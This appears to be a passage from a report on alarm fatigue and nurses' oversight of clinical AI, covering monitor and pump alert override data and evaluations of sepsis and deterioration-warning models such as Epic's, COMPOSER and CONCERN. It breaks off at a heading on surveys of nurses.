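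Researchers therefore often count "actionable" alarms instead of true ones, but the count depends on how they define the term. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, count an alarm as actionable only if staff intervene to stop the patient getting worse. Assessing the patient, changing an alarm limit or moving a misplaced sensor does not qualify. By that definition, an alarm that prompted a nurse to make a useful check on a patient could still count as non-actionable.

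Newer counts show little sign of improvement. In *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU*, monitors produced about 41 alarms per occupied bed per hour, and staff acted on 5% of them. The San Francisco figure comes to 53 per hour when silent messages are included. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* reports a much lower median of 119 alarms per patient per day, or about 5 per hour, in eight intensive care units in Berlin, so differences in hospitals' settings and researchers' counting rules probably explain much of the variation.

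The newest figure comes from 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms at three US hospitals, which *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) used to test software that sorts true alarms from false ones. Reviewers judged 28.6% of the alarms true, compared with 13% of the same type in San Francisco. The set is a research benchmark and not a complete log of one hospital's alarms, so the higher percentage doesn't show that monitors have improved.

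### Whether false alarms slow nurses down

High alarm counts alone do not show alarm fatigue. To test for it, Christopher Bonafide of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and his colleagues put up to six cameras in patients' rooms and timed how long nurses took to enter or look in after an alarm. Their paper, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), covers 210 hours of video of 36 nurses and 40 children. In intensive care, 12.9% of the alarms for a clinical condition were actionable, compared with 1.0% on the general ward.

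The researchers grouped potentially critical alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table gives the response times in minutes from their statistical model.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

Response times roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. This pattern is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the sample was too small to adjust for nurse or patient characteristics, such as how busy the nurse was. Ward nurses who were out of the room also had little information, because the text message sent to their phones contained only the room number and the word "monitor".

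The group's larger study weakened the finding. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the study covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms. After adjustment for other factors, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Nurses responded in 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had several. They took 6.3 minutes when no family was in the room and 11.7 minutes when family was present. They were also faster if the patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention. Part of the 2015 pattern may therefore have come from workload and circumstances.

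A two-hour window can't rule out fatigue that builds up over years, though. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, and more experienced nurses in 8.8. Long exposure to false alarms could explain that gap, but so could skill, if experienced nurses are better at telling which alarms can wait.

Evidence from Sweden also suggests that busy staff slow down mainly in responding to less severe alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments over two months, or 10 to 18 per nurse per hour. About 85% were technical, from causes such as a loose electrode. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms in 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. Responses to less severe alarms slowed by a second for about every five extra alarms an hour, while responses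 to severe ones slowed by a second for every 128. The researchers could not tell which alarms were true, so the quick confirmations do not show that staff judged them correctly.

Klopfenstein and colleagues write that nobody yet knows whether reducing false alarms cures alarm fatigue, partly because a validated questionnaire for measuring the fatigue is recent and researchers had not yet used it to test a remedy.

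### What nurses override on infusion pumps

Pump records are closer to a log of nurses' decisions. A smart infusion pump compares the programmed dose with limits for each drug. If the dose goes beyond a soft limit, the pump shows an alert, and the nurse can confirm the dose and carry on. If it goes beyond a hard limit, the nurse has to reprogramme the pump or turn off the dose checking.

In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. Staff overrode 96.4% of the 3.8 million alerts they could override. The other 3.6% led to about 136,000 changes to infusions. Hard limits, which staff cannot override, led to another 290,000 changes, or 68% of the total.

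The pump industry calls these changes "good catches", meaning that the software stopped what may be a nurse's mistake, not that a nurse caught the software's. Souza and colleagues, who all work for the pump maker Baxter, could not tell how many of the original settings would have harmed anyone or how many overrides were justified.

Many probably were. More than half of the alerts warned of a large change in the infusion rate, which nurses often make on purpose as they adjust a drug to the patient's response. Hospitals' settings also affect how often nurses see an alert. Souza and colleagues counted 33 alerts per 100 infusions that used the dose checking. In *Quantifying the Impact of Infusion Alerts and Alarms on Nursing Workflows*, Yu, Obuseh and DeLaurentis (2021) found that only about 2 in 100 infusions at four US hospitals had any programming alert.

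Some alerts can be very valuable even when staff override most of them. In a neonatal intensive care unit described in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, staff overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum dose. They changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after such alerts, and hard limits stopped 160 attempts to give doses as high as 7 to 29 times the maximum. If a hospital had removed the soft-limit alerts because staff overrode most of them, it would have lost those 2,093 changes.

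*High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* found no significant difference in override rates between drugs that can kill at the wrong dose and other drugs. If nurses were sorting alerts by danger, they might be expected to override fewer for the dangerous drugs, so the result could mean that staff dismiss pump alerts by habit. It could also mean that the dangerous drugs, which nurses adjust often, set off just as many needless alerts as the others.

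To tell whether an override was appropriate, someone has to check it against the patient's record. Researchers have done this for prescribers often enough to allow a systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020). One of the larger studies, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), covered nearly 340,000 overridden alerts. Nearly all the overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's kidney function or age were not. Most of these decisions were not made by nurses, so the proportions may not apply to them. But the results show that an overall override rate can combine good judgment on one type of alert with poor judgment on another.

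### Barcode scanners and drug cabinets

A log can also omit the nurse's decision. In barcode-assisted medication, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug package, and the system alerts the nurse if they do not match the prescription. In 2008 Ross Koppel and colleagues documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to the computer cart or carried pre-scanned drugs for several patients. The system would then record a successful scan even though nobody had checked the wristband at the bedside.

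Direct observation avoids this problem. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, sent observers on drug rounds with 272 nurses at four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the observers were recording. Nurses used at least one workaround in 62.7% of the 5,793 drug administrations observed. The most common workarounds were procedural, such as not scanning at all. Identifying the patient was involved in 28% of workarounds, often because there was no barcode wristband to scan, in which case even a careful nurse couldn't follow the procedure.

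The number of patients per nurse was the factor most strongly linked to workarounds. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when each nurse had six or more patients as when each had five or fewer. For example, if nurses with five or fewer patients used workarounds half the time, those with six or more would use them about 85% of the time. Work experience made no significant difference. In an earlier analysis of the same hospitals, the group had found that workarounds were associated with medication errors.

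The evidence on dispensing cabinets, the computer-controlled drug stores on hospital units, is more limited. *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets* includes a survey of 52 nurses in an operating unit and 29 in intensive care. In the operating unit, 94% said nurses took medicines every day while someone else was logged in, and 48% said they used the barcode in at most two cases in ten. Nearly all the nurses in both units said they recorded what they removed. A cabinet's log may therefore be accurate about which drugs were removed but often list the wrong person as having taken them.

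On a dispensing cabinet, an override usually means taking out a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. A count of these overrides doesn't show whether the patients could have waited for the review.

### Minutes per check

Workload explains why nurses cannot simply investigate every warning. The time needed is roughly:

minutes of checking per hour = warnings per patient per hour × patients per nurse × minutes per check

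In the intensive care unit with 41 monitor alarms per bed per hour, a nurse with two patients would get 82 an hour, or one every 44 seconds. If each check took a minute, an hour's alarms would take 82 minutes to check. Even if she did no other work, the nurse would have to ignore some alarms or judge them from across the room.

Clinical AI usually gives far fewer warnings than that. In the worked example, 20 nurses with five patients each would share 18 warnings, or about one per nurse. If the tool scored patients once a shift, nurses could easily fit in a five-minute check. If it scored them every hour and produced new warnings at the same rate, each nurse would get about 11 in a twelve-hour shift and spend 55 minutes checking them. With eight patients per nurse, checking would take 88 minutes. A hospital can reduce this time by suppressing repeat warnings about the same patient, but the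 checks still add to the work of responding to alarms from every other device.

According to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, staff resolved about three quarters of pump alarms within a minute, while 8% took more than four minutes. Pumps alarm often enough for this time to add up. IVTeam's *Over 65 million infusion pump alarms analyzed* covers 62 million infusions at 107 US hospitals, or about one alarm per infusion. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* cites an estimate that responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time, or more than four hours of a twelve-hour shift.

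The formula leaves out what the nurse was doing when the warning came. Staff in the three Swedish emergency departments described constant interruptions and stress, and none of the departments assigned anyone to watch the central monitors. Almost everyone interviewed thought the whole team was responsible for alarms but the nurse probably had the final responsibility. A physician with ten years' experience told Johansson and colleagues that when the nurse is away, the others may not react because they think the alarm is someone else's problem.

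Staffing matters because a nurse with more patients gets more warnings and has less time for each. The threefold difference in response time between Philadelphia nurses with one patient and those with several is consistent with this, as are the Dutch workarounds. Neither study assigned nurses to patients at random, however. A nurse with one patient is usually nearby, and that patient is often sicker, so some of the difference would remain even if every nurse had time to spare. Response times in Philadelphia also got slightly longer with each hour of the shift, according to HealthDay.

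### Carelessness or a reasonable response

The time a nurse spends to find one useful warning is the minutes per check divided by the share of warnings that are useful. The table assumes two minutes per check. "Useful" means correct in the worked example and actionable for the monitors.

| Source of warnings | Share useful | Checks per useful warning | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 22% | 5 | 9 minutes |
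| Children's intensive care, 2015 | 12.9% | 8 | 16 minutes |
| Children's ward, 2015 | 1.0% | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Children's medical unit, 2017 | 0.4% | 235 | 7 hours 50 minutes |

A nurse who went to every alarm on the last of these units would spend most of a working day finding one that mattered, and would be away from her other patients for that time. Dismissing most alarms there is reasonable, but it is harder to tell whether nurses dismiss the right ones.

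Bonafide thinks they mostly do. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the 2017 study were actionable, and nurses reached those in about a minute on average, HealthDay reported. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) followed nine nurses and asked about their decisions. The nurses chose not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside the room, most often because they knew something reassuring, for example that the medical team was already with the patient.

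This is good evidence against general carelessness but weak evidence of safety, because fifty critical alarms are too few to measure rare failures. If nurses missed one critical alarm in 50 on average, a sample that size would still have a 36% chance of containing no misses. Drew and colleagues describe one such failure, a death in 2010 at a well-known US hospital, where several low heart rate alarms preceded a patient's cardiac arrest and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed.

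Observers judged nurses more harshly in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, rating 58% of intensive care nurses' responses to alarms as ineffective. But they counted ignoring or silencing an alarm without investigating as ineffective whether or not the alarm mattered, so the figure partly measures how often nurses skipped investigating because there were too many alarms to check. After nurses received a manual on alarm management, the share of effective responses rose only from 39% to 47%.

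Nurses can judge which monitor alarms need a response because the alarms come with clues. The sound indicates severity, the screen shows the problem, and a nurse who sees a patient brushing his teeth knows that the movement set off his heart monitor. AI alerts, including those for sepsis, often come with fewer clues. A nurse in the habit of dismissing monitor alarms may dismiss these alerts too, without the information that made the habit fairly safe with monitors.

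## Evaluations of AI systems in working hospitals

Hospital evaluations of clinical AI usually report how accurate the software is, or whether fewer patients die after staff start using it. Neither result shows whether nurses catch the software's errors. To show that, an evaluation has to establish who receives each alert, what that person may do with it, how often they disagree with it, and whether they were right to disagree. Most evaluations cover the first two, but very few check whether the disagreements were right.

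### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic released a model, trained on past patient records, that estimates how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes the model turns vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, but patients had sepsis in only 843 of these, about 12%. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of all those in the study.

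In the Michigan team's evaluation, Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.63. If one patient with sepsis and one without are picked at random, the model gives the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team discarded scores from after a clinician had acted, and the model did much worse.

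A correct alert is of little use if the team is already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to evaluate 38 flagged patients to find one of those 183.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. The company told Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would suit nurses and attending physicians, and that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Epic also said that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model. The reply is reasonable about false alerts, since a higher threshold would have spared nurses many of them. But raising the threshold can only increase the number of missed patients, and the model was already missing two-thirds.

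Later in 2021 Epic publicised an independent study in which its sepsis warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. The study appears to be a small randomised trial in one emergency department, where the alerts went to treating clinicians and pharmacists, so it provides little evidence about nurses.

The two sides disputed thresholds and accuracy, but neither presented data on how nurses responded to the alerts. The Michigan study was a retrospective analysis of stored scores. MedCity News (2021) quoted a concern that the warnings were causing "moral distress" among nurses, who wondered at each one whether they were failing the patient. If this was common, false alerts distressed nurses as well as taking up their time.

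Later research suggested that the model's predictions depended partly on what clinicians already suspected. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* (2024) describes a study in which the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a nurse who gave a patient the first dose could raise the score and then receive an alert about the infection. She might take the alert as confirmation of the team's suspicion, even though that suspicion had led to the treatment that raised the score.

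The number of alerts could also change suddenly. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports a jump in alerts when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling elective surgery.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses decision trees trained on each hospital's own patients, and its inputs include the assessments that nurses enter in the chart. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

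Those figures come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who ran both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version was better at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It is still generally less accurate than some models from research hospitals, such as Duke University's Sepsis Watch.

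When the researchers set each site's threshold to find 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% before. These percentages count each patient once per hospital stay. The alerts are much less informative for a nurse deciding whether to act now, because staff would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

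The new version also cannot give a reliable score during a patient's first hour in hospital unless a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the patients who developed sepsis did so before the system could give a reliable score. A nurse reassured by the absence of an alert during that time would have no reliable score to support that judgment.

Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that a nurse's assessment at the bedside could help separate true alerts from false ones. They did not test this, and it would be hard to test with their data because, like many researchers, they counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If a nurse wrongly dismisses an alert and the patient never gets antibiotics, the patient is counted as not having had sepsis and the alert as false, so the nurse appears to have been right. Clinicians would have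 to review the charts of untreated patients to find such mistakes.

### COMPOSER and the nurse who may say no

In December 2022, two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health adopted COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates every hour a patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. When a patient's data differ too much from the records it was trained on, it labels the case indeterminate instead of issuing an alert. In earlier work, this reduced false alerts by 75%.

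*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient with a high score from the model. The alert lists the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that she will notify a physician immediately. If she suspects no infection, the alert stays silent for eight hours. The hospital gave the alert to nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and miss the alert.

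The workload was small, at about 235 alerts a month across the two departments, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a physician for about 55% of alerts and closed 5.9% without answering. For the other 39% or so, they either suspected no infection or said that treatment was under way. Only the first answer is a disagreement, so nurses openly disagreed with fewer than four alerts in ten.

A rough calculation suggests that nurses stopped at most 56% of COMPOSER's false alerts. In earlier testing at the same setting, 20.1% of its alerts were correct. If that held in practice, about 47 of the 235 monthly alerts were correct and 188 were false. Nurses passed on about 129 alerts. If these included all 47 correct ones, the other 82 were false, and nurses stopped the remaining 106 false alerts. They stopped fewer if they also dismissed some correct alerts.

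Passing a doubtful alert to the physician is often sensible, because it takes only a short conversation and the physician may know more. But it means the physician, rather than the nurse, was the check on many false alerts.

Boussina and colleagues also compared how long patients with sepsis waited for antibiotics, depending on the nurse's answer. For an 80-year-old man with a given level of illness, their statistical model predicts a wait of 7.7 hours from arrival if the nurse chose to notify a physician and 14.5 hours if the nurse mistakenly suspected no infection. The dismissals may not have caused the whole delay, since vague symptoms make sepsis both easier to dismiss and slower to diagnose.

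This study comes closer than most evaluations to checking whether nurses were right to disagree with the AI, but it covers only cases where they were wrong. It left out patients who turned out not to have sepsis, for whom dismissing an alert would have meant catching the AI's error.

After COMPOSER was launched, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. The researchers estimated that 11.4% would have died without it, a relative reduction of 17%, or 22 lives in about five months. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated reduction depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The reduction was statistically significant at one hospital but not at the other. There was also no comparable department without the software during the same period. Six months of preparation and frequent feedback to nurses may have reduced deaths on their own.

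*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a newer version of UC San Diego's sepsis alert, in which a language model screens some alerts before they reach the nurse. Scores above 0.75 still go straight to the nurse. For scores between 0.50 and 0.75, the language model lists possible diagnoses, and the nurse gets an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the model's output also indicates a suspected bacterial infection. This should spare nurses many false alerts, but they have no chance to correct the model when it wrongly withholds one.

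### Rule-based alerts with and without a nurse's judgment

Nurses had much less say in the SCREEN trial, which tested electronic sepsis alerts on the wards of five Saudi hospitals. The software was rule-based. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, set out the rule, which gives one point each for:

- systolic blood pressure of 100 or lower
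- 22 or more breaths a minute
- reduced alertness, meaning a score below 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale

Two points within 12 hours trigger an alert. A nurse can check this in seconds, but doing so would not have let her reject the alert. Her screen displayed an instruction to notify the medical team and record that a physician had received the alert. The physician then recorded whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. Managers had a dashboard showing what percentage of alerts nurses had passed on and how quickly, but the hospitals were not monitoring whether nurses judged the alerts well.

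The trial used a stepped-wedge design. All the wards began with silent alerts, and groups of them switched to visible alerts in random order. On wards with visible alerts, nurses acknowledged the alerts for 73.4% of flagged patients and physicians for 72.3%, according to Critical Care Reviews. These percentages don't measure whether staff agreed with the alerts, because a nurse could acknowledge an alert she thought was wrong, and one who didn't acknowledge it may have been busy or already spoken to the doctor.

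Visible alerts changed care. Within 12 hours, staff gave fluids to 14.4% of flagged patients, compared with 6.8% when the alerts were silent, and tested lactate, a marker of severe illness, in 14.2%, compared with 10.3%. Most alerts therefore led to neither step in that time. Physicians may have rejected many of them or already been treating the patients.

The reduction in deaths appears only after statistical adjustment. Among 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for differences between wards and over time, the risk was 15% lower with visible alerts. The design requires this adjustment because wards switch to visible alerts over time, and later months can differ from earlier ones. In the visible-alert group, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group, so the estimated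 benefit depends on the statistical model having accounted for the pandemic correctly. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticised the published paper for not discussing how small the absolute difference was.

Visible alerts also came with more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more patients starting dialysis or similar treatment, and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics. Some of this harm may have come from treating patients who did not have sepsis, though the trial cannot show that. Catching false alerts would prevent this kind of harm, but the bedside nurse had no formal way to do so.

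A children's intensive care unit in Michigan gave nurses far more control over a rule-based alert. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024) describes software that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. When the total passes a threshold, the bedside nurse has to answer seven questions, including some about the child's mental state, circulation and urine output, and the family's concerns. If the answers score at least four points out of ten, the team comes to the bedside. A lower score silences the alert for six hours. A nurse who is extremely concerned can bring the team with that answer alone.

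Nurses rejected nearly all the alerts they screened. In the winter of 2019–20 they completed 503 screens, of which 8% were positive, and a year later they completed 532, of which 2.2% were positive. Many rejections were clearly right. Breathing treatments and other routine care set off 12% to 15% of the alerts, and one child's chart showed a heart rate of 531, recorded while a vibrating vest was shaking the child's chest.

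A rejection rate of 92% to 98% doesn't show how often nurses were right to reject an alert. The form had no option for a child whom the team was already treating for sepsis, so nurses may have recorded some of these children as negative screens. Sears and colleagues report the numbers of alerts, screens and bedside meetings, but not how many children with sepsis had a negative screen. The share of alerts that nurses accepted fell from 8% to 2.2%, which could mean that the second winter's alerts were worse, or that nurses had become used to clicking through the questions.

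The San Diego nurses passed along more than half of their alerts, while the Michigan nurses passed along fewer than one in ten of those they screened. The Michigan nurses were answering a different form about a cruder alert and had a higher threshold for calling the team, so their lower rate does not mean they were more vigilant.

### Kaiser's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California use a machine-learning model, Advance Alert Monitor, to predict from the electronic record which ward patients will deteriorate within about 12 hours. Its alerts go first to specially trained nurses at a remote centre, who review the patient's chart. If they also think the patient is at risk, they call a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and speaks to the physician.

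Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported results from 19 hospitals in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020. They compared patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold after the system went live with similar patients at hospitals where it was not yet running. After adjustment, the patients at hospitals with the system running were 16% less likely to die within 30 days. The hospitals adopted the system in stages, but not in random order, so other improvements over the same years could account for part of the difference.

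Elven Mitchell, the Kaiser nurse in Modesto who estimates that about half of the central team's alerts are false, receives them as a member of his hospital's rapid response team. He told Scientific American that his colleagues have trouble trusting the alerts. Evaluating each one also takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its AI monitoring tools. The magazine did not report a false-alert rate from Kaiser to compare with Mitchell's estimate. Mitchell did not name the software, but the arrangement he describes matches the Advance Alert Monitor.

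Mitchell's estimate and the lower death rate can both be right. Suppose the software issues 100 alerts, of which 20 are correct, and the remote nurses pass on 36, including 18 of the correct ones. Ward staff would find half of the calls false, but the remote nurses would have stopped 62 of the 80 false alerts and only two correct ones. If half of the calls are correct, that rate is also much higher than the 13% to 26% for Epic's second version. Mitchell sees only the calls that come through, so he can't tell how many false or correct alerts the remote nurses stopped.

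Having remote nurses review alerts first deals with the shortage of time on the ward, because they have no patients of their own to leave. But they mostly work from the same record as the software. If a wrong entry has raised the score, they may read the same entry and agree with the score. The bedside nurse has better information, but by then a colleague has endorsed the alert, which may make it harder to dismiss.

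### When the nurse's own concern feeds the score

CONCERN, a machine-learning early warning system from Columbia University, looks for signs in nurses' charting that they are worried about a patient. Worried nurses check on a patient more often and at unusual times, and they may have noticed pallor or slight confusion well before the vital signs change. CONCERN uses these charting patterns to produce an hourly risk score for the whole care team.

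Sarah Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN, a system that detects when patients are deteriorating, in a year-long randomised trial with more than 60,000 patients and published the results in Nature Medicine in 2025. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, patients monitored with CONCERN had a risk of death more than 35% lower than those receiving usual care, and stayed in hospital over half a day less. They were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. The system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods.

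The benefit likely came in part from other staff acting on what nurses had already noticed. Columbia explains that a nurse can record a concern in the chart without anyone responding to it. A physician who hasn't spoken to the nurse learns something new from a high score. A junior nurse may also find it easier to speak up to senior staff when she can point to the score instead of relying on her own word.

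The same design makes the nurse a weaker check on the software. If her concern has raised the score, a high score does not independently confirm that concern. But she might think it does and check the patient even more often, which could raise the score again.

Missed patients are a bigger problem. Suppose a nurse and a model each overlook 20% of deteriorating patients. If their misses are unrelated, both overlook the same patient only 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20). If the model overlooks exactly the patients the nurse overlooks, both fail 20% of the time, and the model adds no protection. CONCERN probably falls between these cases, since it was trained on many nurses' records and may detect a pattern that the nurse has not noticed. But if a nurse sees nothing wrong and checks a patient as usual, her records will contain little that would raise the score. A heavy workload could also keep the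 score low if a worried nurse has no time for extra checks.

CONCERN is an unusually clear example of a system that depends on nurses' entries, but there are others. Epic's second sepsis model uses nurses' assessments, and the tool that Brad Goettl described uses their notes. When a nurse and the software agree, a hospital can treat that as two separate judgments only to the extent that the software used information other than nurses' entries.

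### Written summaries and AI agents

Generated text has no score for nurses to compare with the patient, so they have to check it differently. In 2026, after surgeons at Children's Health in Dallas had begun using an AI tool that rewrites their notes, nurse researchers there reviewed 117 summaries of children's operations. Intensive care nurses use these summaries when they take over a patient from surgery. According to *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026), the nurses rated the AI versions higher than the surgeons' own in seven of nine respects, including thoroughness, usefulness and ease of understanding, but the AI versions were "not always accurate or up-to-date".

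Those two weaknesses are the hardest for the receiving nurse to spot. She can judge from the page whether a summary is clear, concise and consistent, but she needs the surgeon's note, the surgeon or the child to check whether it is accurate and current. Lindsey Patto, one of the researchers, said that some AI wording makes nurses stop and wonder whether the surgeon meant it. That pause is useful if the nurse then asks the surgeon, but an error in smooth, plain English may not make her pause.

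The review measured the quality of the summaries, not how well nurses catch errors in them. The nurse researchers evaluated the text without also having to care for a newly arrived child. The results therefore show that AI summaries can contain errors even when nurses prefer them, but not how many of those errors reach patients.

Evidence on how many errors nurses remove from AI-drafted notes is scarcer still. A computer can easily compare a draft with the version the nurse files, but the comparison alone doesn't show whether the nurse caught errors. An edit may only change the style, and an unedited draft may be correct or may not have been read. Time savings are easier to measure. Scientific American reports that AI tools that listen to appointments and write the notes save clinicians between almost nothing and 22 minutes a day. But a large saving could also mean that nurses aren't checking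 the drafts, since filing every draft unread would save the most time.

AI agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal, give nurses more to check. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, searched five databases for evaluations published by September 2026 and found 28 reports. They counted a system as an agent only if it met three conditions:

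- It pursued a goal through more than one action.
- New information could change what it did next.
- Depending on the situation, it used an outside tool or source, changed something in its environment or handed work over to someone else.

Of the 28 reports, 13 met all three conditions, 11 failed at least one, and four were unclear. Only two of those 13 reports evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. The robotics studies involved neither nurses nor patients. None of the 28 reports tested who is responsible for an AI error or how a harmed patient could get redress.

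In the patient-facing systems, professionals kept decision-making authority. El Arab and colleagues warn that this is not evidence of an effective check, because a nurse at the end of a process may lack the time, information or ability to interrupt it. They also found no proof that agents reduce nurses' total work once checking and correcting the agents' output is included. That doubt applies to Mount Sinai's claim that its calling agent, Sofiya, saves nursing hours.

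The review covered only peer-reviewed reports in English and did not formally assess their quality. Peer review is slow compared with how fast the technology changes, so hospitals are probably using more agents than the two live evaluations suggest. But there is still little published evidence from those deployments on how well nurses can correct the agents.

### Why fewer deaths do not show that nurses catch errors

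The four warning systems with results on deaths gave staff very different powers to disagree.

| System | What the first recipient could do | Reported change in risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | Nurse could dismiss the alert or notify a physician | 17% lower |
| SCREEN | Nurse had to notify the medical team | 15% lower after adjustment |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Remote nurse could screen out the alert | 16% lower after adjustment |
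| CONCERN | Whole care team saw a score as advice | More than 35% lower |

The percentages refer to different groups of patients, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Still, the estimated benefit was about as large in SCREEN, where nurses had no formal way to reject an alert, as in the two systems that gave them one. Deaths can fall because the software is right about some patients and staff treat them sooner, even if nobody stops any false alerts.

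Patients can fare worse even when the catch rate is higher. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 alerts, 200 of them correct. In this example, acting on a correct alert saves one patient in 10, and acting on a false alert causes one death in 200, for instance from unnecessary fluids.

| | Nurses pass on every alert | Nurses dismiss half of the false alerts and a quarter of the correct ones |
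|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts acted on | 200 | 150 |
| Deaths prevented | 20 | 15 |
| False alerts acted on | 800 | 400 |
| Deaths caused | 4 | 2 |
| Net lives saved | 16 | 13 |
| Catch rate for false alerts | 0% | 50% |

The nurses in the second column catch half of the false alerts but also dismiss 50 correct ones, so three fewer patients survive than in the first. If false alerts were five times as deadly, they would cause 20 deaths in the first column and 10 in the second. The nurses in the first column, who pass every alert along, would then save no lives on balance, while those in the second would save five. A trial that reports only total deaths therefore cannot show whether nurses caught the system's errors or let through errors that did little harm.

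Hospitals also rarely introduce software on its own. The Saudi hospitals ran a sepsis awareness campaign and trained staff as each group of wards joined, and UC San Diego surveyed and taught its nurses beforehand. Part of the benefit may have come from nurses who had learned more about sepsis and recognised it without an alert.

Even if deaths do not fall, nurses may have caught most of an AI system's errors, because they may already have known about the problems it correctly flagged. UC Davis found the BioButton no better than its existing monitors. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that nurses had noticed the sickest patients' decline much faster than the device did.

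## Surveys of nurses

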